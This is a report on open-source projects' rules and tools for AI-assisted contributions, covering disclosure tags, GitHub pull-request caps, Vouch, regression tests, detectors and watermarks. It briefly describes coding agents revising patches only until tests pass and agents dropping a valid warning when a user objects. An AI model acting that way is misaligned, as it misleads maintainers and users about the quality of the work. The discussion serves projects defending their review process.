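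The Linux kernel asks contributors to record AI help in an "Assisted-by" line in the commit message, the note that accompanies a change. A person must still sign off on the code and take legal responsibility for it. The kernel's developers recently dropped a requirement to name the model, because they did not want to give free advertising to companies that sell proprietary software.

Maintainers can use disclosure to decide how closely to check a change, and a remark in the pull request is enough for this. A record of AI use could also help them find affected code if a copyright dispute arose years later, but that requires a permanent mark on each change.

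Projects differ on whether and how contributors should disclose AI use. Of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues examined, 49% required disclosure, 5% stated that it was unnecessary, and the rest gave no guidance. RustPython requires "Assisted-by" and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that coding agents often add automatically, while Apache Kafka accepts "Co-Authored-By". The Python library Requests tells contributors to remove any line that names an AI as co-author. Bonzini's draft for QEMU rejects all the usual labels in favour of "AI-used-for", followed by a word such as "tests" or "code".

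Many projects require disclosure only when AI did a "significant" or "substantial" part of the work, and leave contributors to judge what qualifies. Godot is more specific and presumes that a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial unless someone shows otherwise.

### Human responsibility

Of the 281 policies, 67% required substantial human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and being able to explain the code, and 43% explicitly made the contributor responsible for it. CloudNativePG, which runs databases on clusters of computers, tells contributors that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer to a reviewer's question.

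*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compares the AI policies of six major open-source organisations. It singles out LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, for an "answerability" standard that goes further than government regulators require. But it finds that none of the six policies protects maintainers from excessive work. A rule can establish who is responsible for a patch without limiting how many patches maintainers receive.

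The policy of Fedora, a version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, has influenced rules elsewhere. Lucas Nussbaum (2026), in *General Resolution on AI-Assisted Contributions*, based parts of an early Debian draft heavily on it, along with Linux Foundation guidance and matplotlib's restrictions. The option he later put to Debian voters made contributors solely accountable for their work and asked them to understand it well enough to justify it. The winning option kept that principle and most of his other conditions, such as human oversight of automated changes and protection of confidential information, but made disclosure voluntary.

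Maintainers can test this rule, unlike a ban, by asking the contributor a question. The test fails if the contributor pastes the question into a chatbot, as Lamb and de Icaza have seen people do. This may be why projects are stricter about conversation than about code. Of the 281 policies, 28% forbade AI-written comments and discussion, twice the share that permitted them. The database project DuckDB may hide comments that its maintainers believe AI wrote, so enforcement again depends on a guess.

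### Closure to outsiders

In early 2026 the team behind tldraw, the drawing tool whose founder had published flawed AI-written issues, stopped accepting outside pull requests. The team called this "a temporary policy until GitHub provides better tools for managing contributions", according to Yang and colleagues. The maintainers of PocketBase, a small database server, have also suspended outside pull requests because of what they call "LLM spam". People can still open an issue or discussion there and link to their own modified copy of the code.

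Closing a project to outside pull requests limits review work directly, and maintainers don't have to determine who used AI. But it also excludes every outsider who would have sent good work. Hora and colleagues found only three policies that stopped pull requests altogether and three that limited how many a person could have open. Far more policies threatened to close poor submissions with little or no review (91) or to ban their senders (39).

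### Ostrom's principles applied to a bug fix

Baltes and colleagues assume that nobody can verify whether contributors have disclosed all their AI use, so they would require the same evidence from everyone. They adapt Elinor Ostrom's eight principles for managing shared resources. Under these principles, community members set clear limits on use, fit them to local conditions, and help make and enforce the rules. Penalties start small, and people have a way to settle disputes. Outside authorities respect the community's right to organise itself, and larger bodies deal with problems that no single community can solve.

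Suppose a note-taking program crashes when it opens an empty settings file, and a contributor has a coding agent write a fix. Under these proposals, the contributor states on a form which AI tools they used, which parts they checked themselves, and how they tested the result. Someone who wrote the fix by hand fills in the same form. The contributor also explains the intended behaviour and includes a regression test, which the project runs on the unfixed code too.

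The amount of evidence depends on the risk. A corrected spelling mistake would need only a short description, but a change to how the program stores passwords would need tests and a detailed explanation. If reviewers were short of time, the project could temporarily ask for the fuller evidence on all code changes. Contributors and reviewers would agree on the requirements, and either group could propose changes if the requirements created too much work or let too many faults through.

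Suppose the reviewer notices that the fix replaces any unreadable settings file with a blank one. This stops the crash but could erase someone's settings. The reviewer can ask the contributor to walk through the changed lines and explain how the tests show that they work. If the contributor just forgot to explain the change, the reviewer returns the patch and asks for an explanation. If the contributor can't resolve the concern, the reviewer can reject the patch.

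Someone who repeatedly breaks the rules, for example by lying about AI use, would lose the right to have many pull requests open or to merge code. A contributor who thinks a rejection or a request for a walkthrough is unfair could appeal to a designated maintainer. Ghostty's public list blocks people permanently. An appeal matters more under such a rule because a mistaken judgement could also affect the person's standing in other projects.

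The proposals suit people who intend to keep contributing. Penalties that start small have little effect on someone who sends one patch and leaves, and the median account behind the slop that Raskin and colleagues studied had sent only one. Such a person must still provide evidence, but a model can fill in a form. The regression test is harder to fake because the project can run it. Baltes and colleagues want projects to measure review effort, rework and later defects before and after adopting the rules, which would show whether the benefits justify the extra paperwork.

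### Support for eleven remedies

Afroz and colleagues interviewed 11 maintainers about how they were responding to AI-generated contributions and derived 11 remedies from the answers. They then asked 229 open-source practitioners how likely they were to adopt each one. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" and the researchers' estimate of the effort each remedy requires.

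| Remedy | Effort | Likely to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated checks | Low | 73% |
| Closing submissions with obvious warning signs unreviewed | Low | 71% |
| Checking that contributors understand their work | Medium | 67% |
| Requiring disclosure of AI use | Low | 63% |
| Asking for plans or permission before review | Medium | 62% |
| Fitting AI rules to the project's mission | Medium | 60% |
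| Flagging risky submissions by account age, size and similar signs | Medium | 58% |
| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | High | 48% |
| Judging the contributor's intent before the code | High | 43% |
| Requiring verified identity or endorsement by a trusted member | High | 39% |
| Sharing the sorting of submissions among more people | High | 34% |

Support seems to depend heavily on effort, since all four high-effort remedies had less than 50% support and all the others had more. AI reviewers divided people most clearly, with 48% likely to adopt them and 39% unlikely. Disclosure had less support overall than automated checks, but slightly more people called themselves very likely to adopt it (44% compared with 43%).

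The survey shows what people think they would do, but it doesn't test whether those remedies work. Automated checks ranked first, yet METR found that maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed a project's tests. Sharing the work among more people ranked last, although it is one of the few remedies that would directly add reviewing capacity. Respondents may have doubted that they could find volunteers with enough time and expertise.

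Afroz and colleagues recruited people through their own professional networks and by emailing maintainers and contributors of the 294 projects in their repository study. The respondents therefore included both people who would enforce the rules and people who would have to follow them. People worried about AI slop may have been more willing to answer.

### What changed after projects adopted rules

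Evidence on the effects of AI policies is scarce. The most relevant study, *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished* (Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich, 2026), examined 385 policies and what happened in the projects that adopted them. According to Hora and colleagues, the study found more engagement by maintainers, more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion during review.

The rise in disclosure suggests that contributors respond to such rules. The other two changes are harder to interpret, and neither shows that review took less time or that fewer bad patches arrived. Richer discussion may mean that contributors explain their work better, or that maintainers have to ask more questions. Projects also often adopt a policy because contributions are already changing, so differences before and after adoption may reflect an existing trend rather than an effect of the rules.

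Hora and colleagues say it is still unclear whether banning users or refusing outside pull requests can sustain a project in the long term. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* proposes a more direct test, which would set up projects with rules of different strictness, let autonomous agents contribute, and measure misbehaviour, maintainers' time and contribution quality. This could show which rules agents obey, but it would reveal less about people who decide whether to hide their use of AI.

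### Whether an unverifiable ban is worthless

One of the losing options in Debian's vote called a ban "counter-productive and unenforceable". The drafter of the ban conceded that it could be hard to enforce, but described it as a statement of intent that developers would follow in good faith. A rule can change behaviour even when compliance can't be verified, as Stack Overflow's ban on AI-generated answers seems to have done.

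Whether a ban helps depends on how many people it pushes into hiding their AI use. Suppose 40 of a project's contributors use AI, each submits one patch, and ten of them would ignore any rule. If the project requires disclosure, it receives 40 AI-assisted patches, ten of them unlabelled. If it bans AI and the other 30 people obey, it receives only the ten unlabelled patches. But if half of those 30 use AI secretly, the number of unlabelled patches rises to 25.

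The second outcome is particularly bad for a project worried about copyright, because its maintainers would not know which code to remove. A project worried about reviewer time might still benefit, because it would receive 15 fewer AI-assisted patches. QEMU's original ban also let maintainers refuse work merely because they suspected AI use. Such a rule saves review time but risks rejecting people who wrote every line themselves.

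Some projects also have more reason than others to expect good faith. Debian's developers are established members who can lose their position, while a stranger on GitHub has much less at stake.

### Whether disclosure punishes honesty

Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use can reduce trust in the person who discloses it. Some rules give contributors a further reason to stay silent. Mypy, a tool that checks Python code, closes pull requests from newcomers if a model wrote most of the work with little human input. A newcomer who admits this gives the maintainers grounds to reject a pull request they might otherwise have reviewed.

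Projects have tried to offset this. Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, promises no penalty for using AI but rejects pull requests if it suspects undisclosed use. This makes disclosure safer as long as reviewers keep the promise. Baltes and colleagues go further by requiring the same evidence from everyone, so admitting AI use does not add to a contributor's work. Debian's voluntary approach removes the formal penalty for silence, but reviewers can't infer anything from a missing label. They still have only the code itself to go on, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*.

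The penalty for disclosing AI use may also be small in practice. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) reports that code changes credited to AI drew only slightly more scrutiny and no general backlash. This fits the Microsoft experiment, in which an AI label had no detectable effect. But developers choose when to credit AI, and may do so mostly where they expect a friendly response, so the finding can't show what would happen to developers if a rule required them to disclose it.

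### Whether closure cuts off future maintainers

Afroz and colleagues warn that defensive rules can become a trap. Newcomers take years to become maintainers, so a project that shuts them out may look healthy long after it has lost its future maintainers. In an invented example, a project has ten maintainers, loses one a year, and normally replaces each with a former newcomer. If it closes to newcomers for six months, it will probably recover. If it stays closed for five years, it will have five maintainers left, who must also find time to train their replacements.

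Maintainers can reply that they may leave an open project sooner. If reviewing strangers' patches drives out two of the ten each year, the project has to gain two new maintainers a year through its openness to keep the number steady. Lamb's experience at DataFusion also suggests that too many newcomers can slow the work of regular contributors, who are the most likely future maintainers.

A project that closes pull requests can still keep in contact with outsiders. PocketBase still invites people to discuss problems and show their own fixes, so its maintainers could notice someone promising and invite them to join. Other projects keep pull requests open but restrict AI use on work meant for beginners. Hora and colleagues found rule changes that barred AI from issues marked as easy and supplied with instructions, which maintainers write so that newcomers can learn. Maintainers can't check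 whether people follow this rule either. But the code that solves these issues is worth so little that someone who uses AI to write it gains mainly a contribution listed on their profile.

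## Tools for labelling, filtering and limiting submissions

Maintainers have little time to enforce written rules by hand, so many automate part of the work. Some tools check who sent a submission, while others check what it contains or whether AI wrote it.

### GitHub's new controls

GitHub's older limits on outsiders were temporary. During 2026 it added lasting ones:

| Date | What maintainers can do |
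|---|---|
| February 13 | Turn pull requests off, or accept them only from collaborators (people with write access to the code) |
| June 17 | Cap how many pull requests each outsider can have open |
| June 29 | Accept new issues only from collaborators |
| August 6 | Set one cap for all of an organisation's projects |
| October 28 | Exempt people from the cap by account age or earlier merged work |

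Turning pull requests off is the most drastic option. According to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026), it also hides existing pull requests from everyone, so it mainly suits projects that publish code but don't want contributions. Visual Studio Magazine reported in *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026) that the restriction on issues covers every route, including comments and Copilot. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) worries more about this restriction than about limits on code, because people who don't program mainly report problems through issues.

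The cap is a compromise between an open project and a closed one. GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) and later announcements describe how it works:

1. A maintainer chooses the cap in the project's settings. GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) gives similar steps for a whole organisation.
2. An outsider opens pull requests until they reach the cap. Drafts don't count, but pull requests opened by the person's AI agent do.
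3. GitHub refuses any more until the outsider withdraws one or a maintainer merges or closes one.
4. The maintainer can list trusted people who may exceed the cap, or let GitHub exempt anyone whose account is old enough or who has had enough pull requests merged in the project.

Outsiders can't merge their own work, so the effect of a cap on open submissions depends on how fast the maintainers reply. If replies take three weeks, a cap of three limits even an excellent contributor to about one change a week, so the exemptions matter most in projects where replies are slow.

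### Early results of the caps

GitHub has published growth figures and testimonials, but no measurement of what its pull request limits achieved. The main statistic in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* is that developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026. This growth explains why maintainers wanted limits.

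In the testimonials, Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project for building AI agents, said the cap had "helped us want to review pull requests again". Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a program that installs other software, welcomed it because enthusiastic users had been sending many pull requests that needed nearly identical reviews, a problem older than AI. But GitHub chose these quotations and published them in the month the cap launched, so they are weak evidence of a lasting effect.

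Raskin and colleagues found 1,786 flagged pull requests from 1,074 accounts, which suggests a limit on what caps can do. Even a cap of one per account would have let through each account's first pull request, so it could have stopped at most 712 (40%). The true figure would be lower, because some accounts sent their pull requests to different projects or at different times.

DataFusion's experience was similar. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. It now allows each outsider three open pull requests at a time, not counting drafts, but the total was still rising on December 1. The number of accounts sending the project their first pull request each month had more than tripled between June and October. Because the cap applies to each person, the total can still grow as more people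 contribute. With a cap of three, 20 outsiders can have 60 pull requests open, and 60 outsiders can have 180.

The backlog might have grown faster without the cap. Lamb also values the cap because contributors have to choose which changes matter most and explain their choices, which helps him decide what to review. GitHub could measure the effect of caps better than any single project can, since it knows when each project set one and how many pull requests arrived before and after.

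A per-project cap doesn't restrict someone who sends a single patch to each of several hundred projects. GitHub acknowledges this and is exploring controls that work across projects. Lamb found accounts that had submitted to more than 20 projects in 30 days, and some that had opened over 500 pull requests.

DataFusion uses a script to label "prolific authors" who probably put little effort into each submission. A person still decides whether to close a pull request, but maintainers do so much more readily if a labelled contributor leaves review comments unanswered or pastes in unedited replies from an agent. Lamb had always been reluctant to close pull requests, but came to think that such contributors were taking his attention from the rest of the community.

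### Account age and endorsements

A project can check an account's age automatically, but age is weak evidence of the person's intentions. An age rule would have exempted the long-dormant account whose spelling corrections Neil rejected, but not a student who joined GitHub last week to fix a real bug.

A contributor's earlier merged work is better evidence, especially in the same project. But someone could qualify by sending a few harmless corrections, and rewarding merged pull requests gives people another reason to do so.

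Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, built a tool called Vouch that relies on people's judgement instead. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* describes how a trusted maintainer has to vouch for newcomers before they can take part. In a typical setup, a newcomer first writes to the maintainers to explain what they would like to do. If a maintainer approves, a short comment adds the newcomer's name to a list in the project's files. An automated check closes pull requests from anyone who isn't on the list. Maintainers can also block someone by denouncing them, and projects can choose to rely on each other's lists.

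Vouch restores some of the effort that submitting a patch used to require. Someone sending patches to 500 projects is unlikely to introduce themselves to each one, unless an agent writes the introductions too. Maintainers have to read each introduction first, which saves time only if introductions are much quicker to judge than code. Shared lists could save more time, but they would spread one project's mistakes to others.

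A maintainer can apply a simpler version of the same idea without any software. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang recommends giving each unknown contributor one chance at a maintainer's attention, and requiring anyone who wastes it to do something more demanding to earn another. ezyang bases this advice on years of helping outsiders get patches into PyTorch, a library for building AI models.

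### Tests that a patch must pass

Tests examine the code, so they treat newcomers and regular contributors alike. According to Chiang, Stenberg did not consider pull requests a problem for curl in January 2026, because nobody had to spend time on one until it had passed all 200 automated jobs. But by October curl had limited each contributor to two open pull requests. Tests had probably become a weaker filter, since a coding agent can keep revising a patch until it passes.

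Running a new regression test on the old code, as Baltes and colleagues propose, makes the filter harder to fool. Take the earlier example of a note-taking program that crashes on an empty settings file:

1. An automated job fetches the program as it was before the fix.
2. It adds only the contributor's new test and runs it. The test should fail, because the program still crashes.
3. The job then applies the fix and runs the test again, along with all the others. Everything should pass.

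If the test passes at step 2, it doesn't reproduce the bug, and the job can return the patch before anyone reads it. If the test fails, that might only be because it calls a function that the patch introduces, so the job should also check that the error matches the reported crash. The method doesn't suit new features, which have no old behaviour to compare. It would also accept the fix that replaces an unreadable settings file with a blank one, since the program no longer crashes.

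Baltes and colleagues also suggest mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate errors in the code and checks whether any test fails. For example, it might change "fewer than ten" to "ten or fewer". If every test still passes, none of them checks the case of exactly ten.

Running tests uses computing time, which a flood of submissions can exhaust. In the autumn, test jobs at DataFusion sometimes waited more than seven hours to start. The project then required contributors to run tests in their own copies of the code, using their own GitHub allowance, and the wait on the main project fell to minutes. This is one of the clearest measured improvements from any of these tools, although it saved machine time rather than reviewers' time.

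### Duplicates and AI reviewers

Software can also look for duplicate submissions. It might compare the issues they link to, the files they change and the wording of their descriptions, then show likely matches side by side. A maintainer can usually confirm a match much faster than review both patches. But two patches for one issue may solve it in different ways, so a tool that automatically closes the newer one could discard the better solution.

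Baltes and colleagues consider AI suitable for grouping duplicates, summarising a change and checking a contributor's claims against the test results. People can check this work quickly if the tool links each result to its evidence, but they need longer to check an opinion on whether a patch is good. Baltes and colleagues want projects that try such tools to measure the time the tools save and count the useful contributions they wrongly reject.

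ezyang would give AI a larger role. Agents would do reviews that need diligence more than insight and repair failed automated checks. If a patch is a good idea and only routine corrections remain, the maintainer would take it over, have an agent finish it and merge it without waiting for the sender. The sender should not be able to alter the code after that, for security reasons. Maintainers would pay for the agents' work, so ezyang suggests setting a budget and spending it on the most valuable patches.

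A first filter can become the final decision. Lamb writes that maintainers increasingly approve pull requests, seemingly just because a coding agent has approved them, and that code quality suffers. He now rereads approved changes before they enter the code. In one case he asked for clearer tests, and a change of more than 1,200 lines shrank to 191.

He also stopped a series of patches that each made DataFusion handle one more kind of nested query but made other queries return wrong results. An AI reviewer that looked at one patch at a time could easily have approved them all, because each looked like progress. The maintainers are now designing a general solution.

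### Commit tags and session logs

A maintainer can search a project's history for a tag such as the Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" line and list every change that carries it. The list will omit AI-assisted changes submitted without the tag, so it can't show that the rest of the code is human-written.

Coding agents already keep detailed session logs of the user's requests and the changes that followed. Baltes and colleagues describe a program called Entire CLI, which stores each log in the project and links it to the resulting commit. A reviewer puzzled by a line of code can then open the log to see what the contributor asked for and whether the agent ran the tests.

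A log could also expose sycophancy, for example if an agent warned about a flaw but withdrew the warning as soon as the user objected. Researchers could use such logs to study whether a model's flattery leads to bad submissions, a link still missing from the evidence. But a long log is one more thing to read, and contributors may not want to publish their conversations. Logs also miss code pasted from a chatbot in a browser, so Baltes and colleagues would use them to explain a change, not to prove where it came from.

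### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model leaves in its output. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published one design in 2023. Before choosing each token (a word or piece of a word), the model uses the preceding text and a secret key to divide its vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, then chooses favoured ones more often. Anyone with the key can later reconstruct the lists and count the favoured tokens in a text.

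Suppose a watermark favours half the vocabulary at each step and a text has 200 tokens. Unmarked text would contain about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, so chance is an implausible explanation.

A model has fewer choices when it writes code, because the language's grammar and the names already in the program often determine the next token. Suppose only 40 of the 200 tokens allow a real choice. If 70% of those are favoured, as in the marked text above, and half of the other 160 are, the code contains 108 favoured tokens. Unmarked code would have at least that many about one time in seven. A longer patch would give a clearer result, but the median pull request that Raskin and colleagues studied changed only 37 lines.

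Rewriting watermarked text weakens the watermark. A watermark helps only if the company behind the model adds it, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

### Detectors on prose and on code

AI detectors look for differences between typical AI-written and human-written text, so they need no cooperation from the model's maker. Detectors of prose have improved a great deal since 2023, when Liang and colleagues found that they wrongly flagged most of the essays by second-language writers. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on texts of many kinds and lengths. The best, Pangram, had false positive and false negative rates close to zero. It was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much AI-written text, and it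 also worked well on AI-written text that had been run through software designed to disguise it.

Model-written text is harder to classify when a person has edited it thoroughly. LessWrong's detector did not detect Gemini's part in any of Nanda's four posts. That was an error if the forum wanted to find every text a model had helped to write, but not if it wanted to find only those that nobody had reworked.

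Detectors have done worse on code. *An Empirical Study on Automatically Detecting AI-Generated Source Code* (Suh et al., 2025) found that existing tools performed too poorly for practical use. The study's own best model reached an F1 score of 82.55 out of 100, which combines the share of its flags that were right with the share of AI-written code it found. On an even mix of human and AI code, a model with that score would wrongly flag about 17% of the human code if it missed AI code equally often. Editing may also matter more for code, since many projects reformat it automatically, which erases layout habits that a detector could use.

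### How often a flag is right

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how many submissions are AI-written, as it does for maintainers' own guesses. Suppose a project receives 1,000 submissions and its detector flags 90% of the AI-written ones and 5% of the human-written ones. If 250 are AI-written, it flags 225 of them and about 38 of the 750 human-written ones, so about 86% of its flags are correct. If only 50 are AI-written, it flags 45 of them and about 48 human-written ones, so about 49% are correct.

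The last column shows how much a false positive rate of 0.5% would help.

| AI-written submissions | Flags that are right, 5% false positives | Flags that are right, 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 90% |
| 25% | 86% | 98% |
| 40% | 92% | 99% |

The bottom row may be closest to GitHub today. More than 40% of pull requests there in September 2026 began with an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). This is an average for the whole site, including developers who run agents on their own projects, so a single project's share could be much lower or higher.

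As AI use spreads, a flag is more often right about who wrote the code but less useful for finding slop. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 submissions are AI-written and half of those are slop. The detector flags 360 AI-written submissions and 30 human-written ones. If it catches good and bad AI work equally well, only 180 of the 390 flagged submissions are slop, or 46%. Even if the detector flagged all 400 AI-written submissions and no others, only half of them would be slop.

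The survey estimate that Rudra examined, that 25% of incoming pull requests are slop, is about quality, while a detector estimates whether AI wrote a submission. The 25% figure therefore can't serve as the AI-written share in the table. A detector also can't show whether the contributor tested the code or whether the project needs it. Detectors may still help enforce an outright ban on AI, or a forum's promise that people wrote what readers see, because those rules are about whether AI wrote the submission.

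### Labelling duties in the EU

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act imposes two duties that concern generated text. Companies that provide AI systems must mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect, unless the system only helps with standard editing or doesn't substantially change what the user wrote. Those who use AI to write text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

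These duties have applied since August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendment to the Act gave companies until December 2 to start marking their output if their systems were already on the market.

Neither duty requires an ordinary contributor to label a pull request. The marking duty falls on the AI company. Article 50 lists audio, images, video and text but not source code, so whether the marking duty covers code depends on whether code counts as text. A patch or an answer about a compiler error would rarely count as informing the public on a matter of public interest. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. However, a company that published an unreviewed AI-written article about a dangerous vulnerability might have to disclose that AI wrote it.

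The marks could still help maintainers if they lasted until submission. But a mark stored in a file's metadata is lost when someone copies the text into a pull request, and a watermark in a short piece of code may be too faint to detect.

### Newcomers and compromised accounts

Filters based on the sender can shut out honest newcomers, who have no track record. GitHub admits that restrictions can affect first-time contributors acting in good faith the most, and leaves each project to decide whether to use them. The harm varies greatly between tools. A cap on pull requests still lets a newcomer submit a first one, while Vouch requires them to get a maintainer's attention first. A collaborator-only project rejects a newcomer's code regardless of its quality.

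ezyang accepts that higher standards make it harder for beginners to start in open source, but replies that they now have patient AI agents to help them understand an unfamiliar project. That may help them write a better patch. It doesn't help them if the project won't look at it.

Maintainers' reports of relief deserve weight, because exhausted reviewers may leave and are hard to replace. But maintainers notice a shorter queue within days, while they may never learn about someone who saw a closed project and went elsewhere. A cap is therefore easier to justify than closure, at least where a few people send much of the unwanted work. Where hundreds of strangers send one patch each, a cap will do little, and maintainers face a harder choice between stricter filters and a growing backlog.

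Chiang also warns that these tools reduce the volume of submissions but may give projects a false sense of security. In 2024 someone added a backdoor to xz, a widely used compression tool, after spending about two years gaining its maintainer's trust. In 2025 the Shai-Hulud worm used stolen accounts to publish infected versions of JavaScript packages. In both cases the malicious releases came from accounts that people already trusted, so a filter aimed at strangers would have let them through.

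This is an argument against relaxing review for people on a trusted list, but not against using a cap to save reviewers' time. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, took a cautious approach for the mapping software GRASS, with a cap of 20 and nobody on the bypass list, so that the cap would still apply if someone hijacked a close collaborator's account. That would limit a flood of pull requests, but the cap would not apply to an account with write access, and an attacker needs only one malicious change to get through. Chiang therefore argues for more review capacity and tighter control over who can change and release the code.
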